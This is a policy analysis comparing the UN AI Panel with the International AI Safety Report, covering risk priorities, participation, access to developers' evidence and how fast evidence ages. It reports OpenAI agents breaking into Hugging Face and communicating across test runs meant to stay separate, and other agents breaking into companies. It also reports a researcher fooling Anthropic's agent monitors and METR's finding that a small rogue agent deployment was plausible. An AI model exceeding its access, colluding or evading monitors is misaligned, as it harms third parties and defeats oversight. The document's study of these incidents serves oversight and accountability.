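Some researchers would give priority to severe future risks, because a society that waits for proof may not be able to recover. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would harm a thousand times as many people as some certain harm, its expected harm is ten times as large. But this result depends on the probability. If the chance were one in a million, the same calculation would favour dealing with the certain harm. According to *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), the UN Panel acknowledges in its first brief that no reliable estimate exists for outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers who prioritise severe risks can reply that irreversibility matters even without an estimate. Nobody may be able to withdraw an AI system that has escaped human control, whereas an employer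 can withdraw biased hiring software once somebody notices the bias.

Others would start with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, because the evidence exists. Much of it is in the Panel's own report. About 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, and in 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. Enforcing the law in such cases doesn't require settling whether AI could end humanity. Tucker and colleagues make this argument about corporate liability, which they think already justifies action without "a scientifically contested catastrophic-risk narrative". Salvaggio goes further and calls warnings about existential risk free advertising, since they make the companies' products sound powerful. He may be right about their effect on sales, but that doesn't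 show the warnings are wrong.

Putting documented harms first has a drawback, because harms are documented only where someone has studied them. The Panel finds that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. It lists data annotation, or labelling material for AI training, as part of a supply chain that needs further investigation, but it has no findings on what annotators earn or how employers treat them. A strict rule of evidence first would therefore give the exploitation of these workers a lower priority.

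A third view gives benefits and access the same weight as risks, because for most countries the main risk is being left out. Vaishnaw writes that for India and the global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that a quarter of the world's people are offline. Where doctors are scarce, the most likely harm from AI may be that people never get a useful tool. The panel describes an AI assistant in one country's national health app that was 93% accurate in initial patient triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households ate better when early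 warnings triggered aid before a food crisis had fully developed. An assessment that covered only risks would leave out what countries lose by going without AI.

Countries that gain access to AI still need safety work. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and developers may not have planned for local forms of misuse, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. People in these countries can therefore lack AI's safeguards as well as its benefits.

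People can accept all three arguments and still disagree about priorities. They may differ partly on facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on how to weigh harm that is certain today against a small chance of disaster. The 2026 Safety Report is closest to the first view, although it also covers several present harms and mentions benefits in healthcare, research and education. The UN Panel tries to accommodate all three views, which suits a body that answers to every government but is less helpful to a minister who must choose among them on a limited budget.

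### Does the Panel's definition leave out developers?

Salvaggio's criticism begins by comparing official definitions of AI systems. In 2019 the OECD described them as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act brought back "designed to operate" a year later, but not "human-defined". The Panel uses neither phrase and does not mention objectives. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and says modern ones learn from "experience represented by data".

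Salvaggio argues that autonomy now looks like a natural property of the machine rather than a decision by its makers. He also thinks treating data as "experience" makes software sound human. He sees the influence of Bengio, whose warnings about existential risk focus on what AI might do and so, in Salvaggio's view, draw attention away from the people who build it.

Elsewhere in the July report, the Panel writes about those people quite often. It notes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and says that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for responsible developers. But other institutions can easily copy a definition without the surrounding text.

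The EU's law suggests that this danger is limited. Its definition does not say who sets a system's objectives either, but the law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Legislators can assign responsibility separately from the definition. Bengio's influence is also a poor explanation for the missing words "human-defined", since by Salvaggio's own account the OECD removed them in 2023, before the Panel existed. Computer scientists have long used "learning from experience" as a technical phrase, though readers outside the field could easily take it more literally. A few words about the people who design AI systems would have met much of the objection without making the definition less accurate.

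### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson criticise the Panel's first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ask why the Panel chose this incident and treated it as a new problem of AI agents rather than as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce rules weakly.

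Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. One sentence attributes the failure of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to "agent activity". Another suggests that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group. They think such wording shifts the blame from the company to the model. They consider the proposed solutions too technical, with too little attention to making companies pay for the damage.

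But the brief partly answers these points. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The Panel's press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. The brief also describes civil liability as an established way to place some of the costs on those responsible, though it notes the difficulty of proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm.

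The critics are right to object to some of the wording, such as "willingly", which describes a motive even with a disclaimer that it is shorthand. They are less convincing when they say that the agents' written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given the training data and context. Researchers can use that text to help predict what an agent will do without believing that it has a mind. Some of the main findings also do not depend on the written reasoning. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recounts on its page for the brief that the agents communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate.

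The Panel's mandate limits how far it can address the complaint about liability. The Panel may explain how liability works but may not tell governments to use it. But the mandate does not prevent it from examining liability as closely as it examines misaligned goals.

The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can train an agent badly, test it carelessly and be responsible for both. Bengio was criticizing developers' methods when he said at the launch that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". The remedy is still in dispute. The threat of lawsuits might be enough to make a negligent company improve its security. It can also encourage developers to look for better training methods, but they would still have to find them.

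OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that this language could affect the inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They argue that if investigators concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they risk building OpenAI's defence for it. That is a good reason for investigators to ask who approved the test environment, but it does not show that OpenAI's later interpretation is wrong. That interpretation hardly clears OpenAI anyway, because the company trained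 the models.

As of early December 2026, no Panel member appears to have replied publicly to either article.

### What the military exclusion removes

The exclusion means the Panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or AI that helps armies choose targets or plan operations. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the Panel in 2024, wrote that autonomous weapons raise "serious legal, security and humanitarian questions". The 2026 Safety Report has no section on military AI either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in diplomatic negotiations under a UN convention on conventional arms, but neither of the new assessments supplies evidence for those talks.

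The Panel's scope includes government uses of AI other than military ones, such as a police force's camera network. Its July report discusses surveillance of whole populations by states and businesses.

Whether the Panel may assess a chemical or biological weapons risk from AI depends on who would use the technology. The Panel may consider whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a military laboratory do the same.

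The excluded part raises different scientific questions because state programmes already have trained staff and equipment. Trials with novices test whether AI can make up for missing skills, but for a state programme the question is whether AI lets experts do something new, or do it faster and with less chance of detection. The Panel can still study help for experts, since a terrorist group might recruit some, but it cannot assess how such help would affect rivalry between states. The Safety Report's stated scope has no such restriction, and its discussion of cyberattacks already includes groups linked to governments.

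The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes" from the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's first brief came close to this limit by suggesting that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", a term the UN usually uses for the Security Council's work. Two days after the brief's release, Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI and international security. A future incident could challenge this limit more directly, for example if a company's agents broke into a defence ministry's network during a test. The resolution's wording suggests that the Panel could still study a civilian company's mistake, but a government that wanted to keep the details secret could argue otherwise.

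## Who takes part: China, the United States and the Global South

A country can take part in an assessment in three ways. Its government can nominate experts or vote on them, its experts can write the text, and its researchers can produce the studies that the writers review. A country may do one of these without the others. The US government backs neither AI body, for example, yet people at American institutions make up about a third of the Safety Report's writers.

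### Where the nominees and writers come from

The table sorts participants by the UN's regional groups. "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The Safety Report figures come from the contributor list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The UN Panel figures come from the nationalities given in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The last row counts participants from the Group of 77 and China (G77), the UN's bloc of 134 developing countries.

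| | Countries nominating advisers, Safety Report 2026 | Writers, Safety Report 2026 (by employer) | Senior advisers, Safety Report 2026 (by employer) | UN Panel members (by nationality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 13 | 29 | 18 | 15 |
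| No employer, or location unclear | – | 3 | 2 | – |
| Total | 29 | 33 | 24 | 40 |
| Of these, G77 and China | 12 | 1 | 4 | 19 |

More than two thirds of the UN's member states belong to the G77. Citizens of G77 countries hold nearly half the seats on the UN Panel, and G77 governments make up about 40% of those nominating advisers to the Safety Report. But only one of the Safety Report's 33 writers works in a G77 country. Eleven work at American institutions and eleven at British ones.

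Bengio's team has brought in more outside reviewers from developing countries. New reviewers in 2026 include the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian industry association NASSCOM, and two African companies, Qhala and Digital Umuganda. These reviewers can correct a claim about Kenya or India, but the writers have usually chosen a section's subject before anyone reviews it.

An employer's country is an imperfect guide to a person's expertise. Jane Munga, a senior adviser who specialises in African technology policy, and Scott Singer, a writer who specialises in China, both work for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Nationality can also be a poor guide to where a person's employer is based. The UN Panel's two American members are academics, according to Euronews, but the Council on Foreign Relations article reports that four members have their main jobs at large American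 technology companies. Those four must therefore be listed in the table under other countries.

The Panel's seats also bear little relation to population. India, with over 1.4 billion people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000, each have one member.

### Whose studies the experts review

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by country or language of the works either body cites, although the UN Panel has acknowledged that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings.

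Several governments raised the problem of missing evidence on 19 June 2026, when the Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Morocco said that there were no data for whole countries. Uganda said that developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Indonesia asked the Panel to work with researchers in the global South and use more regional case studies, and the EU asked how the Panel would capture evidence from places where data are scarce. Co-chair Maria Ressa replied that the Panel had paid a lot of attention to languages and would keep engaging with every region. Neither co-chair explained how the Panel would find the missing studies.

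It would help if the Panel classified its 386 references by where the researchers work and, separately, by whom they study. The two can differ, as when a team in California tests a chatbot in Swahili. The Panel could do this in a few days and publish the result with its next report. A health minister in Senegal could then see how much of the evidence came from places with clinics and languages similar to Senegal's.

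Adding members from poor countries cannot fill this gap by itself, because the Panel reviews existing research rather than doing its own. But these members may know of work that others would miss, particularly in languages other than English, and they can point out when a general claim depends on evidence from a few rich countries.

The IPCC has had the same difficulty for much longer. By its own count, 37% of authors for its fifth set of reports came from developing countries and "economies in transition", mostly former communist states. The share rose to 44% for the sixth set and 51% for the one now under way. It is less clear how much this changed the content. In 2022 the summary of its report on climate impacts named colonialism among the causes of vulnerability for the first time. The broader group of authors may help explain this, but the research they were reviewing had moved in the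 same direction. A year earlier, the IPCC could not judge whether heavy rain had changed in several parts of Africa, because there were too few data or published studies, a gap that including African authors could not fill.

### China

China takes part in both AI bodies. It nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its adviser to the Safety Report. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) had one writer from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and another from a Hong Kong university. Two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. Both professors and the Concordia writer returned for the second edition.

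Chinese companies have become less involved. The AI developer Zhipu reviewed the first full edition, but none of the 18 companies listed as reviewers of the second is Chinese. This is a loss for the report, which has a section on open-weight models. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and their developers know the most about how they were built and what safeguards they have.

China also voted for the UN Panel's members. Its two nationals on the Panel are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. China has mainly asked for help with "capacity-building", which means giving poorer countries the skills, equipment and institutions to use and shape AI. At the June briefing, its representative warned against an "AI Iron curtain" and encouraged countries to share open-source technology. He also hoped for "practical, effective,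 and actionable" recommendations, although Bengio had already told the meeting that the Panel does not make any.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomed the Panel's July report as "positive and pragmatic". It praised the Panel for putting the Global South at the centre of governance and noted that the report credited Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It also said that the two Chinese members made the assessment more complete "from a Global South perspective". That description suits China's diplomacy better than its position in AI, since only the United States produces more notable models. Fudan wanted the Panel to look further into the export controls that the United States uses to limit China's access to the most advanced chips.

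Xinhua, China's state news agency, mostly summarised the Panel's press release in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and included Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But a university commentary and a news story are weak evidence of what Chinese ministries think. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution summary of a private discussion among policy specialists, is somewhat better evidence. Unnamed participants said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law.

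China is building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Brookings participants noted that it had no Western members and few African ones.

### The United States

The United States was among the countries that agreed to the Safety Report at Bletchley, and the Commerce Department supplied the American adviser for the first full edition, Saif Khan, and later a successor. But the second edition lists no American nominee. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts but then declined to back the final version.

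The United States does not appear to have explained its decision not to back the report. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks earlier, so the decision may have reflected its attitude to international cooperation in general more than any objection to the text. Backing the report would have committed it to very little, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent governments' views.

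The United States objected to the UN Panel only after letting its founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. On the same day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. It had evidently not decided to force a vote on AI.

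Six months later, the United States requested a vote on the Panel's 40 members and, with Paraguay, voted against them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

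America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine abstained. It supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian member, whom it accused of links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The American argument is weak as a criticism of the Panel, which can neither regulate nor recommend regulation. It is stronger against the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss rules, and against what some governments want the Panel to become. In June the G77 asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", but India, a G77 member, told the co-chairs to avoid "policy prescription". The United States could have found support for a narrow mandate if it had taken part and argued for one, as it did before joining the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

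The United States still takes part in some international discussions of AI. No American spoke at the June briefing, but a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, addressed the Global Dialogue in July and emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. Washington also leads groups of its own choosing. At a summit it held in June, 34 other countries signed its statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership".

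### What an assessment loses without Washington

A government's absence affects the text less than one might expect. Eleven of the Safety Report's writers and nine of its 24 senior advisers work at American institutions, and the leading American developers reviewed the second edition. An absent government also cannot hold up publication, because neither AI body needs governments to approve its findings.

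One loss is American officials' knowledge from testing models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and made earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. An official who had seen the results could warn the writers that a draft understated a problem, even if the details had to stay confidential. The UK AI Security Institute can partly make up for this loss, because it also tests frontier models and supplies most of the Safety Report's secretariat.

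The greater loss is probably in the findings' influence. Most frontier developers are American. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their markets, but the US government has the most direct power over what these companies do in their own laboratories, including with models they never release. US officials have less reason to trust or even read an assessment they had no part in. If the Safety Report found that developers needed to test models before using them internally, the US government would be best placed to require those tests, but it declined to back the report.

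### Should governments have guided the UN Panel?

Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in the UN Panel than they were given. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, described the dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc proposed a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and wanted them more involved in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Although Oweke took part in the dispute, he presents government involvement as both a source of legitimacy and a danger to scientific credibility.

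One argument for the G77's position is that most of its members rely on AI systems they did not build and cannot inspect, so they have good reason to want some influence over the body that assesses those systems for them. Governments are also more likely to use an assessment that answers their questions. The IPCC and IPBES let governments set the agenda while experts judge the evidence, which suggests that government influence and expert judgment can coexist. Formally excluding governments doesn't make countries' influence equal, because a country with famous universities and money to donate can still have influence, while a small country may need an official channel. Government nominations could also bring in good scientists who are little known abroad.

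Opponents feared that governments would use such a channel to protect themselves. A ministry could nominate a loyal official instead of a scientist, or use "guidance" to steer the Panel away from surveillance or another awkward subject. The EU put scientific independence first throughout the negotiations, and France told the co-chairs in June that the Panel's legitimacy would depend on complete independence. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member shows that one expert's connections can quickly cause a diplomatic dispute, even when the Secretary-General has drawn up the list. A body of 193 governments would also need time to agree on any guidance, and the Panel has to report every year.

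Guidance from governments would probably have changed the Panel's priorities. Before the first Global Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Supporters of the G77's proposal could argue that this is why governments needed a way to guide the Panel, and opponents could reply that such guidance would have drawn attention away from the risks.

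The G77's case is stronger on nominations than on guidance. If governments nominate candidates and someone else chooses among them, governments can widen the pool without controlling the result. The resolution came close to this by letting the Secretary-General choose, but it included no channel for guidance. When the General Assembly adopted it, the G77's representative said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities.

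The G77 has done fairly well without formal powers. Ressa told governments in June that the global South was very well represented on the Panel and had a strong voice in looking for AI's opportunities. The Panel's members also included capacity-building in the theme of one of their seven working groups. China and the G77 had pressed for this subject, although the members may have chosen it simply because they thought it important. But the G77 cannot require the Panel to take up a subject, and it may ask for that power again when the General Assembly considers the Panel's future.

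## Evidence that developers hold and evidence that arrives late

Neither AI body can require a company to hand over information. Their experts depend on what developers publish or show to others, and on what outsiders can find out by testing. By the time the experts have written this up, developers have often released newer models. Persuading a company to share private evidence adds to the delay, because the evidence gets older during the talks.

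### What developers know and outsiders do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on their own tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot see this information, and that leading companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders learn some of this information, partly from system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

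| What the developer has | How outsiders learn part of it | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Research papers, documentation of open models | Where the data came from and how the company filtered it |
| Internal test results | System cards, audits | Results the company left out, and details others would need to repeat the tests |
| Usage records | Company studies of anonymised conversations | The records themselves, which contain users' private information |
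| Incidents | Company disclosures, victims' accounts, public databases | Incidents that affected nobody outside the company |
| Unreleased models | Tests by government institutes and a few independent groups | Almost everything else |

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a published training recipe would help competitors and some details would help attackers. But secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and it makes safety harder to judge. Suppose a model gives poor answers about dangerous viruses. If the developer removed that material before training, the protection may be fairly robust. If the developer only trained the model to refuse such questions, users may find a way round the refusals. An assessor who doesn't know which method the developer used can't tell how strong the protection is.

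Scientists usually test a doubtful result by repeating the work, but this is barely possible with leading AI models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university can spend to check a company's claim. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past a billion dollars by 2027.

Open-weight models solve part of the problem because researchers can download and test them for as long as they like. However, the developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies.

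### How private facts get into an assessment

Assessors get evidence soonest when the company publishes it. System cards come out with the model, and assessors can cite them the same day, but the company chose the tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, while drug and aircraft makers face standard, independent assessment. The Panel said confidence in a model's safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

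Government institutes can test models before release, under agreements with the companies. Their officials see more than the public does, although the Panel writes that they mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Officials might then not share what they learn with others. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their hacking abilities, and later had OpenAI limit the preview of GPT-5.6. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. An international panel will struggle to interpret the results of government tests if it doesn't know what the officials were looking for.

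Legal duties are a newer way to get evidence from developers. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, published safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Even if these measures work well, much of the information will go to regulators. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office must respect business secrets when it decides what to pass on, and neither AI body has a right to see the reports.

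Some facts come out because an employee goes to a journalist. A leak can reveal what a company left out of its system card, but assessors can seldom check it against the company's records, so it is usually more useful for deciding what to ask the company than as a basis for a finding.

### The evidence behind the first UN brief

The UN Panel used several of these routes for its brief on the OpenAI agents, drawing on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research.

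Much of the detail could only have come from OpenAI. Global Issues, citing the brief, reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents used an internal software tool, so an outsider could not have counted the messages without access to OpenAI's records.

Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own records of the break-in and little reason to make OpenAI look good. Assessors rarely have a second source like this. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no second source, and people outside the company might never have heard of the incident.

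METR's investigation meant the Panel did not have to rely on the companies' word alone, but the Panel also inherited any mistakes in METR's interpretation. Tucker and colleagues object that research cited in the brief, including METR's report, treats the agents' written messages much as if people had written them to one another. Panel members can question METR's reasoning, but they would need OpenAI's permission to read the full set of messages and interpret them for themselves. The obvious check would be for a second team to study the same records.

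The facts also came out in stages. Early news reports described agents that had reached the internet and hacked other companies. By 18 August, Hiscott and colleagues had reported new details of how OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before the attack. A brief based on the first reports would have missed this cooperation, which is very important for designing safeguards. The Panel gained by waiting until September, and the brief still came out quickly by the standards of any older assessment body.

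The same newsletter mentions that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems. Tucker and colleagues question the Panel's choice of the OpenAI case. The Panel may have chosen it partly because few incidents come with accounts from two companies and an outside investigation. That would be a sensible reason, but if assessors keep choosing the best-documented incidents, they will learn most about the companies that disclose most, and a secretive company may look safer than it is.

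### What better access would cost

A confidential briefing is the easiest remedy and could take only days. A company tells a few assessors about a result it will not publish, and they make sure their text doesn't contradict it. But readers then see a firmer or weaker sentence with no source for it. The IPCC accepts unpublished material only if reviewers can see it, so it would not accept evidence from a private briefing. A company might also refuse to tell all 40 members of the UN Panel, who come from 37 countries including China and Russia, how well its newest model can break into computers. If it briefed only some of them, the members would no longer be judging the same evidence.

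Under structured access, a company lets named outsiders examine its models or records on agreed conditions. METR tried this on a large scale in early 2026 for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the group tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them. Companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

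METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Nobody could have worked this out from system cards alone, because they mostly describe one model at the time of its release, and this risk also depends on how a company uses and monitors its agents.

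This kind of access has its own drawbacks. The four companies took part voluntarily, so METR's conclusions do not cover developers that stayed out. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. Some such control is probably necessary to get access at all, but it lets a company keep an embarrassing fact from readers, who can't tell whether any company did so. The work is also slow. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and the report was published on 19 May.

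An assessment body doesn't have to repeat all this itself. It can cite a group like METR, as the UN Panel did in its brief, and spend its time checking the group's methods. It could also ask companies to give a second group access. The Panel's July report gives one reason to want deeper access than outsiders usually get. Researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being honest. Independent evaluators can do this for a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

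Mandatory incident reporting would reveal events that companies now keep to themselves. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain public databases of AI incidents, but these cannot include incidents known only inside a company. Bengio and colleagues write that the lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well companies' safety practices work or how consistently companies follow them. If companies had a legal duty to report, assessors could eventually count incidents from year to year and see whether a new safeguard had made a difference.

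Deciding what to report is difficult. An agent might get past a restriction during a test and be back under control a minute later. If that counts as an incident, officials may receive thousands of reports they have no time to read, but if it doesn't, they won't learn of near misses that could have warned them of something worse. Companies will also write more guardedly if they expect their reports to be used in lawsuits. Aviation authorities deal with this partly by protecting people who report honest mistakes. Critics who want AI companies to pay for the damage they cause might oppose giving those companies similar protection, and a good law would have to separate the duty to report from any immunity for the harm.

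Of these remedies, incident reports would probably help an international panel most, because they would produce evidence that many people could use, year after year. But they require legislation, and then agreements between countries to share the reports. Structured access is available now, to the extent that companies agree to it.

### How old the evidence is

The IPCC works in cycles of six to seven years, and each volume takes a long time to finish. For its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, it stopped accepting new studies at the end of January and published in August. The AI bodies have been much faster, but new models have still appeared between the latest evidence they used and the publication of their reports.

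| Publication | Latest evidence | Released | Models that appeared in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full Safety Report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | o3 (test results only), DeepSeek-R1 |
| First Key Update | August 2025, for some test scores | 15 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Second Key Update | Models released up to July 2025, for its main figures on attacks | 25 November 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
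| Second full Safety Report | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| UN Preliminary Report | May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before release |
| First UN brief | August 2026, for METR's investigation | 21 September 2026 | Less relevant, since the brief examines one incident |

The dates for the Key Updates apply to particular figures, and both updates also use other evidence. The figures on attacks were the oldest at publication, probably because researchers can't attack a model's safeguards until they have the model, and then need months to finish and write up the work. A developer can publish a benchmark score on the day of release, so readers will tend to get newer evidence about what AI can do than about how well its safeguards work.

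The UN Panel's July report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over a year, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, at the slower rate and 2^(12/4), or 8, at the faster one. At these rates, if a model could complete a one-hour task when the writers finished, a model a year later could complete a task of between three and eight hours.

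| Age of the evidence | Example | Growth if length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Second full Safety Report on the day it came out | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | The same edition in early December 2026 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | The same edition in June 2027, when the next summit meets | 5.9 times | 23 times |

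Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, the same formula gives more than thousandfold growth even at the slower rate. The trend can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but it shows why an AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would be mostly out of date.

The table also shows that the wait between editions matters far more than the time spent finishing each one. Suppose a body publishes once a year and takes two months to review and print its text. Just before the next edition, its evidence is 14 months old, and task length has grown by a factor of 4 to 11. Cutting review and printing to one month would lower that factor only to between 3.6 and 9.5. Publishing every six months, while still taking two months to review and print, would lower it to between 2.2 and 4. A body that wants to stay current should therefore publish more often before it shortens its review.

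### Is four to seven months still right?

The Panel's range appears to be the newest published estimate of this doubling time that either body has used. The Safety Report's figures fit the faster end of that range. In October 2025, Bengio and his co-authors reported a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling about every four and a half months. An article Bengio and colleagues published the same day gave a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which is almost exactly the same rate.

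Progress may have been faster since then. According to URIBurner's summary, the figure for the agents METR assessed in February and March 2026 was more than two days. If that means two eight-hour working days, task length had grown about eightfold in roughly seven months, a doubling time of less than two and a half months. The comparison is rough because METR was testing unreleased models, while the earlier figures came from the public record. The measure was also becoming saturated, according to the summary, meaning that the tests no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the best agents accurately, so researchers may lose their best measure of the speed of AI progress when policymakers most want it. METR has published a separate note on how much such results depend on modelling assumptions.

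The doubling time also applies to a narrow kind of skill. METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. Many findings in the two bodies' reports also have little to do with task length. A statement about how many languages AI handles well, or who owns most of the computing power, won't be wrong by a factor of eight after a year. Assessors can reasonably leave such findings unchanged for a year or two and concentrate on those that go out of date fastest.

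### Key Updates and thematic briefs

The Safety Report team created Key Updates for this purpose. In his foreword to the first one, Bengio wrote that important changes in AI could happen within months, "sometimes weeks". The two updates came out six weeks apart, and each covered only the subjects from the January 2025 edition on which there was new evidence.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can use a thematic brief to respond to an event. The Safety Report could do that too, but its updates so far have followed broad areas of research. The Panel can also keep revising a brief. For its first one, it promises to post new versions at the same link and list the earlier ones, so that readers can see which version they have. This suits a subject on which facts are still coming out, but it works less well for journalists and officials who quote the first version and never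 return to the page.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the first Key Update would keep the full report's high standards and expert input, but it had fewer outside readers. The 2026 edition had dozens of outside reviewers, while the acknowledgements list five people who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second, which the UK government published. The first update also lists the senior advisers and the governments' Expert Advisory Panel, so it still had some review. But a company or a group in Kenya that could have corrected a full edition may not have had the chance to correct an update.

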